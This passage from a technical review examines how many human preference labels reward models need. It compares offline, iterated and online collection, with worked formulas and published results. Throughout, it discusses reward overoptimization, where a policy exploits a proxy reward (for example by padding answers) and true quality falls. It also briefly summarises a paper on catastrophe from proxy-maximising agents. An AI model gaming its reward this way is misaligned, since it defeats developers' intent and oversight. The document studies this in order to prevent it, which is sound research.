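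So coverage can still grow exponentially when answers share features, if the best answers use features that the reference policy rarely shows. In more favorable cases it grows much more slowly. Nobody has measured coverage for the preferences that developers train on, and it probably varies between tasks. Kim and colleagues also prove that using labels on the updated policy's answers avoids the slow offline rate.

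*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument about an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy over the outcomes of its actions, without any KL budget. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough agent does worse than an untrained policy, which is too incompetent to do much harm. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many labels. The paper's alternative is to limit the agent's capability by the right amount, which both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A KL budget plays a similar role in Aouad and colleagues' law.

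The law also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. Choosing them during training can require far fewer labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used simulated feedback and matched the result of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000.

### Why the law does not apply directly to reinforcement learning

For a reinforcement-learning run that ends at 50 nats, the law with p = 0.01 gives an absurd minimum of more than 10^23 labels. The law describes a policy that gets as much reward as possible out of each nat. Best-of-n comes close to this, but reinforcement learning does not.

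Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a possible conversion. They prove that, for a penalty of strength β, the largest possible gain in score is the covariance, across the reference policy's answers, between the score and a weight equal to e^(score/β) divided by its average. A developer can estimate this gain and the best policy's KL divergence from sampled answers before any training. After a reinforcement-learning run, the developer can use these estimates to find the smallest KL divergence at which any policy could have reached the run's score. That figure, rather than the run's own KL divergence, would be the natural one to compare with log M. The conversion is practical only for moderate optimization, because estimating the effect of very rare answers takes a very large sample. It has not been tested as a way to set a label budget.

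Reinforcement learning may also gain less from a given reward model than best-of-n does. Hou and colleagues used the same reward models for both, and reinforcement learning produced considerably smaller gains on reasoning tests. Over more than 200,000 training prompts, the reward model's score kept rising, but results in mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then levelled off, so adding prompts without adding labels helped little. Larger policies also gained less. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy of 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one of 200 billion. The larger policy presumably had fewer mistakes left to fix, and a reward model much smaller than the policy may not detect the ones that remained.

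The law also leaves out the fall in gold reward after the peak. In the model, the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the labels, and a policy optimized against that proxy gains exactly as much gold reward as the proxy predicts. Gold reward would level off at the limit set by the labels. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that use their labels less well than the ideal one. Better training methods could reduce the fall, but they could not raise the gain above the limit if the model's assumptions held.

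### Returns on real preference data

Studies with human labels usually report the accuracy of the reward model rather than the gain after optimization. Their results also suggest that each improvement requires multiplying the number of labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives this rough fit for reward models trained on judgements of helpfulness:

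accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of labels. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the labels adds about one percentage point, and a model ten times as large adds 1.6. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% with labels alone would take about 200 times as many, or some 16 million. The fit is specific to that dataset, and the curves looked quite different on a set of summaries.

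Other datasets have given larger gains. In *WebGPT* (2021), on a model that answers questions by searching the web, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by only 0.4%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The safety dataset gave the largest gain, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model, and larger reward models gained less from extra data on all four datasets. At 4.7 points per doubling, a gain of eight points would take only about three times as many labels. Because the gain per label can differ so much between datasets, a developer would do better to measure it on a small sample than to rely on a figure from another dataset.

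These figures come from test pairs that resemble the training pairs. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that more data did not always help and sometimes made performance worse. Accuracy on familiar pairs can therefore keep rising while the reward model gets no better, or even worse, at judging other kinds of answers.

In *WorldPM*, a much larger experiment, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes instead of commissioned labels. They built 15 million pairs from answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, every model's loss fell as a power of the number of pairs. On tests with a correct answer to each question, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, while the smallest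 did not improve on any of them. On tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, extra pairs brought no lasting improvement at any model size, and the loss sometimes rose.

Style seems to be part of the reason. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the judges continued to favour long answers. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the curve was also flat on a test set labelled by trained annotators, where correcting for style made little difference. Stack Exchange voters may also have different preferences from those of the people and models behind the tests. The result is therefore better evidence that one group's preferences only partly predict another's than that preference data in general stops helping.

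Reward models also need more labels to learn some preferences than others, as answer length shows. On Stack Exchange pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, the reward model was 82% accurate very early in training. Where they preferred the shorter one, its accuracy started at 57% and improved only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Optimization tends to make answers longer, so the reward model's accuracy matters most in cases where the shorter answer is better.

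Label quality can matter more than any of this. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), adding 12 million unchecked public preference pairs did not improve a reward model. With pairs that people and language models had checked, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, and about 290,000 pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed improved the final model further, which suggests that those labels were wrong more often than right. The noise in Aouad and colleagues' experiment is much less harmful because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on close calls and cancel out over many comparisons. When labels share a consistent error, adding more of them only reinforces that error in the reward model.

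Selecting labels carefully can also reduce how many are needed. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that adding data beyond the most useful 10% to 15% of a large preference dataset brought only marginal improvement.

Cheap data can also replace some expensive data. Wang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the Stack Exchange votes and trained it further on about 7,000 carefully labelled pairs. When the model was used to pick the best of 64 answers, the chosen answers scored 70.3 on Arena-Hard, an automatic test of chatbots. Answers picked by a model trained on 100,000 pairs from another dataset, without the votes, scored 67.9. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the votes may not explain the whole difference. But training on the votes first raised the Arena-Hard score for each of the three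 datasets they tried, though by less for the largest, which has 800,000 pairs, than for the other two.

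## Collecting new labels in rounds

The scaling laws for a fixed set of labels assume that people judge only the reference policy's answers. In iterated collection, people also judge the optimized policy's answers, and developers use those judgements to correct the reward model before optimizing further.

Ideally, each round of optimization stops before the gold reward peaks. If the policy learns to pad its answers in the first round, the next batch will contain padded answers. People will prefer shorter ones, and the second reward model will learn from those choices where extra length stops helping.

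*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines the procedure formally. In each round, the developer updates two policies using all the labels so far, draws m prompts, has both policies answer each one, and asks for m labels. In principle m could be 1, but in practice it is very large because updating a language model takes a lot of computation.

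### What the scaling law predicts for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to this procedure. A single round that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gains d(a − b·log d) in gold reward. If the developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model for each, every round covers d/k and gains

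(d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k))

There are k such gains to add up. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total is

R = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The first term is the gain from a single round, so splitting the distance adds b·d·log k. The table uses invented values of a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 20.

| Rounds | Distance per round | KL divergence per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
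| 1 | 20 | 400 nats | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 nats | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 nats | 2.6 | 10.3 |

This comparison overstates the benefit of extra rounds, because a sensible developer would stop a single round before d = 20. With these values, a single round peaks at d = 10.3 with a gain of 3.1. Compared with that peak, two rounds gain about twice as much (6.2), and four gain a little over three times as much (10.3).

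The result depends on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues stated but did not test. The first is that a and b stay constant, which requires each new reward model to be as reliable on the current policy's answers as the first was on the reference policy's. The second is that distances add up, so that four rounds of length 5 end at a distance of 20 from the reference policy. They based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew during their single-round training runs.

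They also warn that the formula can only hold up to some number of rounds. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it predicts implausibly large gains from very short rounds. With the values above, 80 rounds would gain about 28 standard deviations, which is already the most any policy could gain within 400 nats if gold scores follow a normal distribution (the ceiling s√(2K) from the previous section).

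### From exponential to proportional growth

The formula doesn't include the number of labels, but if every round needs the same number of labels and covers the same distance, the total grows in proportion to the distance. With 5,000 labels per round and rounds of length 5, reaching d = 20 takes 20,000 labels. Reaching d = 40 takes 40,000 and yields twice the gain. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, each additional nat multiplies the number of labels, and going from d = 20 to d = 40 adds 1,200 nats.

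Gao and colleagues ran no experiments with several rounds, so this proportional growth is an inference from the formula. It would not hold if later rounds needed larger batches to keep a and b constant.

The two laws differ so much because they make opposite assumptions about generalization. Aouad and colleagues' model includes no generalization, so extra rounds can't raise the ceiling set by the number of labels. The k-round formula assumes that each batch improves answers in general, so the next batch starts from a better policy. Real reward models do generalize, but the formula makes the much stronger assumption that they generalize equally well in every round.

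Splitting a fixed budget of labels into more rounds also helps less than the formula suggests. If a developer split 8,000 labels into eight rounds and trained each reward model only on its own batch of 1,000, every batch would fall below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found, and all eight models might be nearly useless. Even above the threshold, a smaller batch gives a worse reward model. If splitting the budget raised b from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, four rounds would gain 3.9 instead of 10.3, not much more than a single round gains if stopped at its peak. Training each reward model on the old labels as well as the new ones can avoid some of this loss.

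### An experiment with four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several versions of the procedure, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters as a simulated judge. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty too weak to restrain it much. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for every set-up except one, which had four seeds.

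In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as the policy had restarted from the initial model each time. Later rounds helped less, and most methods gained little after the third. Every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round.

This plateau is weaker evidence against the k-round formula than it may seem. Every round starts from the same policy, so distances don't accumulate across rounds and only the reward model improves. When Wolf and colleagues kept all the old labels, the training set grew from 1,000 labels to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, so the second round doubled it but the fourth added only a third. If gains follow the logarithm or square root of the number of labels, they would shrink in much this way even if every batch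 were equally informative.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds: keeping them all, discarding them, and sampling equally from every round so that the training set stayed the same size. Keeping them all gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling equally did slightly better than using only the newest batch. Most of the benefit of old labels therefore seems to come from having more labels in total, although mixing labels from different rounds may help a little.

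Fresh labels also helped. With only the newest 1,000 labels, the fourth round still did much better than the first, which had also used 1,000, so the difference must come from which answers the labels covered. But producing those answers took three earlier rounds, bringing the total to 4,000 labels. Showing that the extra rounds are worthwhile would also require running a single round with 4,000 labels, all collected on the initial policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues don't report that comparison.

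They also tried combining the successive reward models instead of the labels, by averaging either the models' scores or their parameters. With small reward models, neither method was clearly better than using only the latest model. By the fourth round, with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the labels.

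Restarting each round from the initial model was the most robust choice, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimization had reduced the variety of its answers, so later rounds had little variety to learn from. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with restarting from the initial model or recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

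The k-round formula describes continuing from the last policy, but the failure of that procedure here doesn't necessarily contradict the formula. These rounds ran far past the peak, and the formula also predicts a loss from rounds that are long enough. A fairer test would stop each round near its peak before continuing. The experiment does show that a bad round can damage the policy in ways that a better reward model doesn't repair, and the formula leaves this out.

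### What laboratories have disclosed

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early programme of this kind at Anthropic. Crowdworkers first labelled 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from a model with no preference training yet. They then labelled 52,000 comparisons of answers that an early reward model had picked, usually as the best of 16. Over about five more weeks, Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons of answers from updated policies, or about 4,400 a week. Roughly once a week, it combined the new labels with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Anthropic showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

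Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the weekly labels. The preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only comparisons from the first batch, while the other had about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

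This is some of the best evidence from human labels that the choice of answers people judge matters, as well as the number. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because another third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage. Anthropic also thinks its crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of freshness.

In the same project, the final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the first stage, 70% from the best-of-16 stage and 67% from the weekly stage. Good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones, so later rounds probably need larger batches of labels to make the same progress.

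Meta collected far more labels for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons of helpfulness and safety, collected in 14 weekly batches averaging about 100,000 each. Later batches were larger and contained more near-ties. The helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had found one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had found the difference negligible or were unsure. Reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended, which may be why Meta kept buying labels. However, the growing batches don't fit the simple picture in which every round needs the same number of labels.

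Meta trained five successive versions with reinforcement learning from these 14 batches, so it updated the policy less often than it received labels. Each version started again from the base model, but progress carried over because Meta fine-tuned it on the answers from earlier versions that the reward model had scored highest. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the version just before. Touvron and colleagues noticed that the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems, and the problem went away when they included the best answers from all earlier versions. They give no figures, but the result suggests that training on older answers can preserve skills that the latest answers don't cover.

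Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the reward model on all the preference labels it had at the time, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the newest batches. This makes sense because a reward model has to rank both good and bad answers, so old pairs remain useful for training it. DPO changes the probabilities of the specific answers in each pair, so it gains little from answers the policy no longer produces.

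Meta also discarded near-ties, sampled the two answers from different models, and made prompts harder as the models improved. Harder prompts are a reason to collect new labels even if the reward model is still as accurate on the old tasks. The paper gives the mix of labels (82% general English and 7% coding, for example) but not the total number.

These models are all several generations old, and developers have disclosed little about their successors. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Nie and colleagues give the most detailed recent account, which covers 15 versions of Meta's social chat model that came out about once a month between January 2024 and April 2025.

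Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on batches of labels collected before and after its training. The September 2024 model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its own latest batch, but on only 57.2% from a batch dated 25 days later. On pairs from live conversations with annotators, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Retraining with the new batch restored most or all of the lost accuracy. The final reward model, trained on all four batches, did about as well as earlier ones on the old batches, or better. They credit this to consistent annotation guidelines. The result is further evidence for keeping old labels.

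The drop may not be mainly due to gradual changes in the policy. The September reward model's accuracy was 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the three batches that followed its training. If the policy had steadily moved away from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on, accuracy should have kept falling. Each batch may instead have differed in other ways, such as its mix of conversations or which product features were new. Labels from the current month were clearly valuable in this project, but we can't tell from these figures how quickly labels would become outdated if only the policy changed.

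Prompts can go out of date as well. In a chat, the prompt includes the model's own earlier messages, so old prompts contain messages the current model would no longer write. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth. Refreshing the prompts is one of the cheaper ways to keep training relevant because it requires no new preference labels.

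### How long a round should last

Every round uses up a batch of labels, which gives developers a reason to make rounds long. The limit is how far the policy can move before it overoptimizes. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a round that stops at a fraction f of the distance to its peak achieves

f(1 − log f)

of the gain available at the peak, whatever the values of a and b. Stopping halfway, which uses only a quarter of the KL divergence, therefore keeps 85% of the gain. Going twice as far as the peak keeps only 61%, and the damage may carry over if the next round starts from the same policy. Since developers can't locate the peak precisely, it is safer to stop somewhat early.

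Nie and colleagues arrived at a similar rule by experience. They track a new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model scores its answers above the old version's. For version 12, the win rate was 70.7% with a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% with one trained on internal conversations. When users tried the new version, breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for about 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.4 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. Because the exact threshold is based on one clear failure, it is only a rough guide, and other products would need their own.

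Practical constraints limit how short a round can be. Each batch has to be large enough to improve the reward model, and developers need time to train and test each version. Nie and colleagues' tests with users took a week each. Labels commonly arrive in weekly deliveries, and Lambert notes that developers must book labellers for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Developers therefore can't always wait until the policy is ready before ordering labels, and a batch that arrives before the training pipeline can use it may be out of date by the time it is used.

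Developers can also look for signs that a round has gone on too long. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic split its existing labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with the other. The two models' scores were similar until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

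This check needs no new labels, but it can miss errors that both halves share, since both contain answers from the same earlier policies. Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 comparisons from every new batch to test their reward models. This avoids the problem when the batch comes from the current policy. A developer can also label a small sample partway through a round, use it to test the reward model and decide whether to continue, and then add it to the training data for the next reward model.

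## Collecting labels continuously and choosing what to ask

If rounds become short enough, iterated collection becomes online collection, in which each label covers answers the current policy has just written. One such label can be as useful as many labels on older answers. Suppose the reference policy pads 1% of its answers and optimization has raised that share to 40%. A thousand pairs from the current policy contain about 800 padded answers, compared with about 20 in a thousand pairs from the reference policy. A developer who kept labelling the reference policy's answers would need 40 times as many labels to see as much padding.

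Continuous collection also lets the developer use the labels collected so far to decide which pair to ask about next. With a fixed dataset, the developer has to choose the pairs before seeing any of the labels.

### Coverage

The factor of 40 is a measure of coverage, which is how well the labelled answers represent those the policy will come to prefer. For any one answer, it is the probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the labelled answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work with the largest value of this ratio, C, so a small C means good coverage. No answer counts more than C times as heavily among the new answers as among the old ones, and therefore

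average squared error on new answers ≤ C × average squared error on old answers

With C = 40, a reward model with a squared error of 0.01 on the old answers could have a squared error of 0.4 on the new ones. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to C times the square root of the squared error on the old answers. If C doubles, that squared error has to fall to a quarter to keep the same guarantee. This takes four times as many labels if the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

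Training methods differ in which policies the labels have to cover. DPO needs a moderate C for every policy the model could turn into, including absurd ones. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs it only for policies near the reference policy, because the penalty keeps the model there. The reference policy has no penalty, so the optimized policy's average score must be higher by at least its own penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. If scores lie between −R and R, the score can rise by at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

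DPO has no such limit, which is why it can shift probability onto unjudged answers, as Rafailov and colleagues found. Song and colleagues show how small an error this takes, in an example with three possible answers, one of which the reference policy never writes. DPO's implied score for an answer depends on the logarithm of its probability, so if training underrates both familiar answers by a small amount e, it also makes both too improbable. The missing probability goes to the third answer, whose share is

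1 − exp(−e/β)

With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the unjudged answer 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. With a separate reward model, underrating both answers equally would do no harm, because only differences in score matter and the KL penalty rules out an answer the reference policy never produces.

To address this, Song and colleagues train with DPO on the old labels while computing a KL penalty on unlabeled answers generated by the current policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter summarizer, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. Some of the advantage of online training is therefore available without new labels.

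But a KL limit doesn't guarantee good coverage. If the reference policy writes an answer once in a billion times, and a new policy writes it 10% of the time but is otherwise unchanged, the new policy is only about 1.7 nats from the reference, yet C is 100 million. The old labels almost certainly don't include that answer, and training on unlabelled answers won't show whether it is good, so someone has to judge it.

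### Answers that the policy rarely writes

Online collection can also miss good answers, because a policy only gets labels on what it writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can be extremely slow. Their example has just two possible answers, and the reference policy hardly ever writes the better one. They analyse an online version of DPO that samples a pair from the current policy, gets a label, retrains and repeats. With a KL penalty of strength β, there is a substantial chance that it still hasn't found a good policy after

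½ × exp(1/(8β))

labels. That is about 134,000 labels for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. Nothing is wrong with the labels. Nearly all of them compare the worse answer with itself.

This is a worst case, which arises when the penalty is weak enough to let the policy move very far from where it started. It matters most to a developer who wants the model to do something new. If all the good answers are already fairly common, passive sampling will find them.

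Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. It pairs one answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and it adds a small term to the loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers, which shifts the policy towards less familiar ones. This follows the principle of optimism, which treats an untested answer as if it might be excellent until it is labelled. Labelling it then either identifies a good answer or improves the reward estimate.

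With this change, the number of labels needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as

C* × log N / ε²

where N is the number of policies the model could become. C* is the coverage under the best possible choice of answers to label, instead of under the reference policy. In the two-answer example C* is at most 2, because labelling both answers equally often covers every policy to within a factor of 2, and the exponential cost disappears. The full bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is no use for setting a budget. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different way of sampling pairs, with a bound on the total shortfall during learning that grows only polynomially in all the model's parameters.

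The experimental support for XPO is thin. Xie and colleagues ran three large rounds on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, with another model supplying the preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.4 and the same procedure without the extra term scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such results by three or four points, which is more than either difference.

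### Online and offline training with the same labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether coverage explains why online training works better. They used a gold model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public preference datasets. They trained one policy directly on those pairs. For the other, they fitted a proxy to the same labels and used it to judge pairs that the policy generated during training. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss function, IPO. Neither run used any further gold labels, so "online" here means only that the policy kept generating new answers to train on.

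The online policy did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Both policies eventually overoptimized.

Tang and colleagues then saved all the data the online policy had trained on, 4,000 batches of 32 pairs, and used it as an offline dataset. A new policy trained on the batches in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. Training in random order did hardly better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, although the answers and judgements were the same. Light shuffling did no harm. So for this kind of training, each pair has to resemble what the policy is writing when it learns from that pair, and including the right answers somewhere in the data isn't enough.

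Better answers didn't help much either. Offline training barely improved on the starting policy when the finished online policy wrote both answers in every pair and the gold model labelled them. Pairs in which at least one answer came from the starting policy worked much better. A policy apparently learns little from comparing two excellent answers that it would not have written.

How much the order of human labels matters seems to depend on the training method. When Tang and colleagues switched to a simpler loss that only makes preferred answers more likely, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The shuffled data also came closer to online training as they made the policy larger, on two of the three datasets they tested. A reward model should be even less sensitive to order, because it has to rank old and new answers alike, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results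 by keeping every old label. So for a developer with a separate reward model, it probably matters a lot whether the labels cover the policy's current answers, and much less what order training uses them in.

Even with online sampling, the proxy agreed with the gold model less and less often as the policy moved away from the labelled answers, and only new labels can correct this.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

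Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected new labels throughout training and chose what to ask. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, science and mathematics, and used each prompt for one label. They simulated the human labels with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback. They used this reward model to score two answers to each prompt, then picked the preferred answer at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores, so the labels contained some noise.

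They collected labels in batches of 64 and compared four methods.

| Method | Whose answers get labels | When the models change | Which pair gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial policy's | After all the labels are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The latest round's policy's | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start on all labels so far | Two random answers |
| Online | The current policy's | Every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
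| Information-directed | The current policy's | Every 64 labels | The most disputed pair out of 16 answers |

The online methods kept a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, as online DPO does, but even the best version of this approach was not competitive. One reason may be that a reward model lets the policy learn more from each label. After every batch, the policy in the online methods learned from the labelled pairs, from other answers to the same prompts that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and then from 64 further prompts without labels.

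**A nudge against collapse.** Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get suddenly much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a very small change. Their policy update multiplies the push on each answer by

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer would beat the other one, and ε is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. Take p = 0.7 for the better answer. Without the nudge, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an invented ε of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15, so the pair as a whole gets a slight push upwards. Stopping before the collapse, or training more slowly, also avoided it, but both gave a lower win rate.

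A likely reason is that pushing an answer down moves its probability to other answers, including some that nobody has judged. The same thing happens in Song and colleagues' three-answer example. A small net push upwards keeps more of the probability on answers the policy wrote.

For the information-directed method, Asghari and colleagues estimated what the reward model doesn't know by adding 100 small networks to the top of it, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each one is the sum of a random network that never changes and another that learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of relevant labels, the trained parts compensate for the random ones and all 100 give similar scores. Where there are few, the random differences remain and the scores vary more.

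The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 networks then estimates the probability that the first answer would win. The method sends the judge the pair whose estimates vary most across the networks.

The variance among the networks' predictions is a better guide to which pairs to label than how close their average is to 50%. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that the first answer is preferred, the two answers are probably about equally good, and another label would improve the reward model very little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, one label can show which half is wrong. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

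Coste and colleagues used disagreement in the opposite way, as a reason to distrust a high score. A developer can do both, asking people about a disputed answer and not relying on it in the meantime. Both uses share the usual weakness of ensembles. If all 100 networks make the same mistake about an answer, there is no disagreement to prompt a question.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier work on choosing comparisons reported two- to fivefold reductions in labels, on a narrower range of prompts. Choosing the pairs produced only part of the tenfold reduction, because the periodic and online methods, which picked pairs at random, also did much better than offline training. The reduction is therefore smaller when compared with collecting labels in rounds, as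 Anthropic and Meta were already doing years ago.

The simulated judge gave all the labels in this experiment and also decided the final win rates, so the result has the usual limits of gold-reward experiments. Asking about the most disputed pairs may also work less well with human annotators, because the pairs that are hardest for a reward model to rank may be hard for people too. If annotators disagree about them or answer carelessly, the pairs that should be most informative could get the noisiest labels. In one study with feedback from human experts (discussed again under written feedback), selecting the samples did not help.

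Collecting human labels also takes time. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels require about 313 batches, and each batch must be labeled before the next can start. That takes 13 days at one batch an hour around the clock, or more than ten months at one batch a day. Larger batches would shorten this, but the labels would be somewhat staler and the questions would be chosen with less information. Products with many users already receive some kinds of feedback continuously. Nobody has shown how much of the tenfold saving would remain with batches of, say, 5,000 labels.

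The theory of choosing which comparisons to ask for doesn't fill the gap yet. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that earlier methods mostly have worst-case guarantees, and offers one that depends on how hard the particular preferences are to learn, which is closer to what a developer would want to know.

### The projection to a billion labels

Asghari and colleagues go on to predict that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. They get there by fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

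w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the formula gives a win rate of 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Each doubling of the labels multiplies the share of comparisons the policy still loses by 2^(−b). Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match n labels collected online:

n_offline = a_offline × (n/a_online)^(b_online/b_offline)

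If the two methods had the same b, the saving would be the same at every scale. The predicted growth in the saving therefore depends entirely on the ratio of the exponents, which can be estimated from the headline figures. As the number of online labels rises from 20,000 to 1 million, a factor of 50, the matching number of offline labels rises from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. So the ratio is about log 5,000 / log 50, or 2.2.

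The prediction is very sensitive to that ratio. At a ratio of 1.8, 1 million online labels would match about 230 million offline ones, while at 2.5 they would match 3.5 billion. Small errors in fitting the two curves could easily produce differences of this size.

The bigger problem is extrapolation. Offline training used at most 200,000 labels, but its curve extends to 5,000 times that number. The online curve also extends to five times as many labels as there were training prompts. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. Coverage theory gives a reason to doubt this for offline training. If the initial policy almost never writes the best answers, offline training's win rate might level off well below 100%. In that case, no number of offline labels would match the online method, and a ratio of offline to online labels would be meaningless. The online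 curve might flatten too, since Hou and colleagues saw gains level off when they scaled up reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model.

I would put little weight on the figure of 1,000.

The online half of the prediction is testable, since Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2. Nobody is likely to buy the billion labels on an untrained policy's answers that testing the offline half would require.

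### When online training does worse

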